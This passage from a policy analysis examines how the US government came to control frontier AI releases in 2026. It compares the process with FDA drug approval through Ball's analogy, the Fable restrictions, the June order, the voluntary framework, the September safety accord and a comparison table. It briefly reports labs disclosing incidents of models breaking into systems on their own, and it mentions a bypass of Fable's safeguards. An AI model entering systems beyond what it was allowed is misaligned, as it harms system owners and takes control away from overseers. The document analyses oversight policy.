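Ball made the comparison in a story in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while Fable was offline. He imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, whose officials boast that they will never license drugs. A company announces a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, so it restricts the drug to selected patients. The nervous government offers to look at companies' safety data before they release new drugs, and insists that the offer is voluntary. The company has already done its own study,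 so it declines and begins selling the drug. A handful of patients are hospitalized, but none die. The company replies that the benefit to millions outweighs the harm, and the government bans the drug indefinitely.

In Ball's analogy, a country goes within weeks from almost no drug regulation to rules that experts find incomprehensibly strict. He thinks the United States did the same with AI, and that frontier developers now need "an explicit green light" in practice. He blames Anthropic as well as the government, because he thinks a company already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon should have known better than to rely on the wording of a voluntary policy.

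The story is harsher on Anthropic than the known facts justify. In the story, patients were injured and the drug company ignored an offer, but nobody has described a victim of the Fable bypass, and Anthropic had not yet received such an offer. The story is more accurate about the officials, who had no procedure between doing nothing and banning the product. They had no settled way to ask for a label change, a smaller group of users or another study. FDA reviewers can ask for all of these, and do so far more often than they ban a drug outright.

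The three writers agree that the government was controlling releases without admitting it, but they differ on what to do about it. Londoño wants Congress to pass a narrow statute with checks on officials, while Ball's immediate advice to Anthropic was to make a deal. Anthropic had said on the evening of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

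### A benchmark that a law could use

Just Security's essay, published the week the order was signed, was more hopeful about it. The essay accepts most of the difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell found in an FDA for AI, but argues that hacking is an exception because a software flaw either exists or does not, and a model either exploits it or fails. In its view, Trump built most of what a compulsory system would need when he told the NSA to turn such tests into an official threshold, but he declined to make it binding.

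The essay's main objection to voluntary review is that the developers who matter most, such as a reckless laboratory or one controlled by a hostile government, can decline to take part. The companies that cooperate are probably less worrying, and any of them could stop cooperating.

This is a good argument about capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra's December success against a hardened British test network suggests that such tests can identify the most dangerous models. But a capability benchmark would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because everyone already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, and the order does not provide for testing them. Anthropic's promise to submit its safeguards along with its models partly fills that gap for one company.

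### From July to December

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The interview came two days after Fable came back and six days before GPT-5.6's general release. Krishnan described such a body as a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", and said one was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

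This has proved correct about institutions, since by early December there was no such agency and no general licence for models. Krishnan also repeated Susie Wiles's line from May that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. That was harder to believe because, that week, about 20 organisations had GPT-5.6 and everyone else was waiting for it.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, about on time. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The White House did not release the text. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories supported testing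 but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models.

The next step addressed companies' internal controls rather than model releases. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises four layers of safeguards: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the work and make sure problems get fixed.

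The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems on their own. It also applies while a company is still training a model, which partly addresses Helen Toner's objection that release rules miss what happens inside the laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents of that kind before the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Drug companies also fund much of their own regulation through fees, but they cannot pick their reviewer. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Even if an auditor found serious faults, the accord would not stop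 the company from releasing the model. The signatories left open the possibility of legal requirements, agreeing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place, including those to keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, some may begin work before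 they know what to check.

### Drug approval, the order and practice

The table compares the seven parts of drug approval with the June order and with events up to early December. The order's text contains almost none of them. In practice, the government came close to the first two, which are the power to keep a product off the market and the requirement that its maker show it is safe. But companies still lacked the public standard, written reasons and right of appeal that limit the FDA.

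| Part of drug approval | Text of the June order | Practice, June to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on sale without approval | None. Section 3(c) withholds authority for licensing. | No general ban. Export controls that lasted 18 days took Fable offline, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. |
| Burden of proof on the maker | None. A developer can release a model without showing anything. | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce before Fable could return. OpenAI waited while CAISI ran more tests. |
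| Required trials | None. Developers may offer access for up to 30 days. | CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Fable's safeguards. Six companies promised to hire outside auditors. |
| Public standard | None. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. | Commerce named no standard for Fable. The August framework was still confidential in September. |
| Review deadline | A limit of 30 days on early access, but none on deciding whether a model is covered. | GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview. Neither company had a published date by which the government must decide. |
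| Reasons and appeal | None. Section 5 creates no rights that a court could enforce. | The 12 June letter gave no reason. A customer sued, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. |
| Monitoring after sale, with power to withdraw approval | A clearinghouse for software flaws, but no new power to withdraw a model. | A report from Amazon led Commerce to restrict Fable three days after its release, with no hearing first. |
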